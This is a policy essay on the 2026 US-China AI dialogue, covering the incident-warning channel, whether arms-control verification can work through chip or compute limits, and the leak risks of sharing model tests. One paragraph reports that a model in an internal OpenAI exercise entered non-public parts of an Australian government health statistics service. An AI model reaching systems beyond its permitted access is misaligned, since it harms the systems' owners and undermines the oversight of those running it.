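Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected a first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. The meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

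At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to make the dialogue regular and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House said that both sides would use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

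On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US institute and whoever China chose to send would have done that work. But China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that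 AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His reported remarks did not mention exchanging testing methods.

By early December 2026 the United States and China had an official dialogue, which the Treasury ran on the American side, and had agreed to set up an incident channel. Neither had announced a standing link between their technical testers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel, what they must report, or how the other side should respond to a report.

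Such incidents do cross borders. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a Chinese model did this to an American agency, the people on duty would have very little time to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. The definition of a "control incident" that the US institute published in October would be a reasonable first draft for the channel. It would also help to staff the channel with people who have investigated such an accident. The British institute has several because it had an accident of its own.

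### Can arms control fit a general-purpose technology?

AI models are harder to inspect and control than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and monitor factories and silos, and missiles have few peaceful uses. A model is a set of files that anyone can copy, and the same model may help one user write a tax return and another break into a bank. The Asia Society paper warns that an arms-control framework may be unworkable for the testing and release of frontier models because so much commercial interest is at stake. It also doesn't expect a single shock, like the first atomic explosion, to focus attention on the dangers. It foresees a mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and small steps on dangers that both sides already recognise, rather than one treaty.

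The usual reply is that computing hardware can be counted, since chips are physical objects, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and few factories can make them. Counting chips works best for new models and hardly at all for existing ones, because it cannot reverse the release of a model whose weights a company has already published.

Counting chips is also difficult. Washington lets China buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence, but in November it tightened the rules on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A count of the chips inside China would miss the ones in those data centres. According to Bessent, China has ordered few H200s and is building up its own chip industry. American customs records would not cover chips made in China, so inspectors would have to visit Chinese factories to count them.

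The more serious problem is that researchers keep finding better ways to train, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Suppose that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After a little more than three years, a developer could get with 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶. A site with 10,000 chips would need 29 days instead of 290, and it would not have to declare the run. The limit would have to fall over time, so the agreement would need a body that both sides trusted to say by how much. Nuclear negotiators did not have this difficulty, because the amount of explosive energy in a kiloton does not change.

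The test ban may be a better comparison than missile limits. It prohibited an event rather than limiting the number of weapons, and experts argued about whether they could detect that event from outside. A large training run is also an event. It lasts for weeks, uses a great deal of electricity and needs equipment that somebody sold, so in these respects it should be easier to detect than a small explosion in a salt cavern. It is harder to detect in another respect, because data centres do ordinary work all year round that looks very similar to training, while nuclear explosions have no everyday commercial equivalent. A ban on some training runs therefore seems possible to verify if governments accept inspectors, but a ban on dangerous uses of models does not.

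### Would cooperation give away secrets?

Suspicion of joint work between American and Chinese testers is reasonable. The Asia Society paper mentions Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, theft of intellectual property, and "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of another. It concludes that hacking will be an especially delicate subject for the talks. Tests can also leak, and a developer can use a good hacking test, which consists of realistic problems with automatic scoring, to train a model to hack. A rival can learn what is possible, and roughly what to aim for, even from the score alone.

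Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials make the reverse argument, that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but Chinese officials can read this too and will assume that the Americans have come to collect intelligence. Fowler and Pavlovskii worked on that assumption and were still useful to each other for decades.

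How much leaks depends mainly on what the two sides exchange. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. Nuclear, biological and chemical dangers may be a good place to begin, because neither government wants a model to help a terrorist group or a third country build such weapons. The Energy Department's laboratories and Anthropic have already shared the method behind their nuclear filter with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Showing Chinese testers the same method would reveal little more, as long as the filter's warning signs stayed private.

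Starting with open-weight models would be even safer. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes have already assessed. A Chinese team could run the same tests on the same files, and the two sides could compare scores and argue about the differences. This would not expose any secret Chinese model, and the United States would reveal only some of its testing technique, such as how much computing power to allow for each attempt. That technique has some value to a rival, but Chinese developers presumably know how to get good performance out of their own models.

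The risk is much larger if either side lets the other test a closed frontier model. AI has no proven equivalent of the equipment that protected bomb secrets in 1988. The closest is the secure area inside the chip, and until engineers can build one that withstands a government's attacks, neither side should let the other test its best model.
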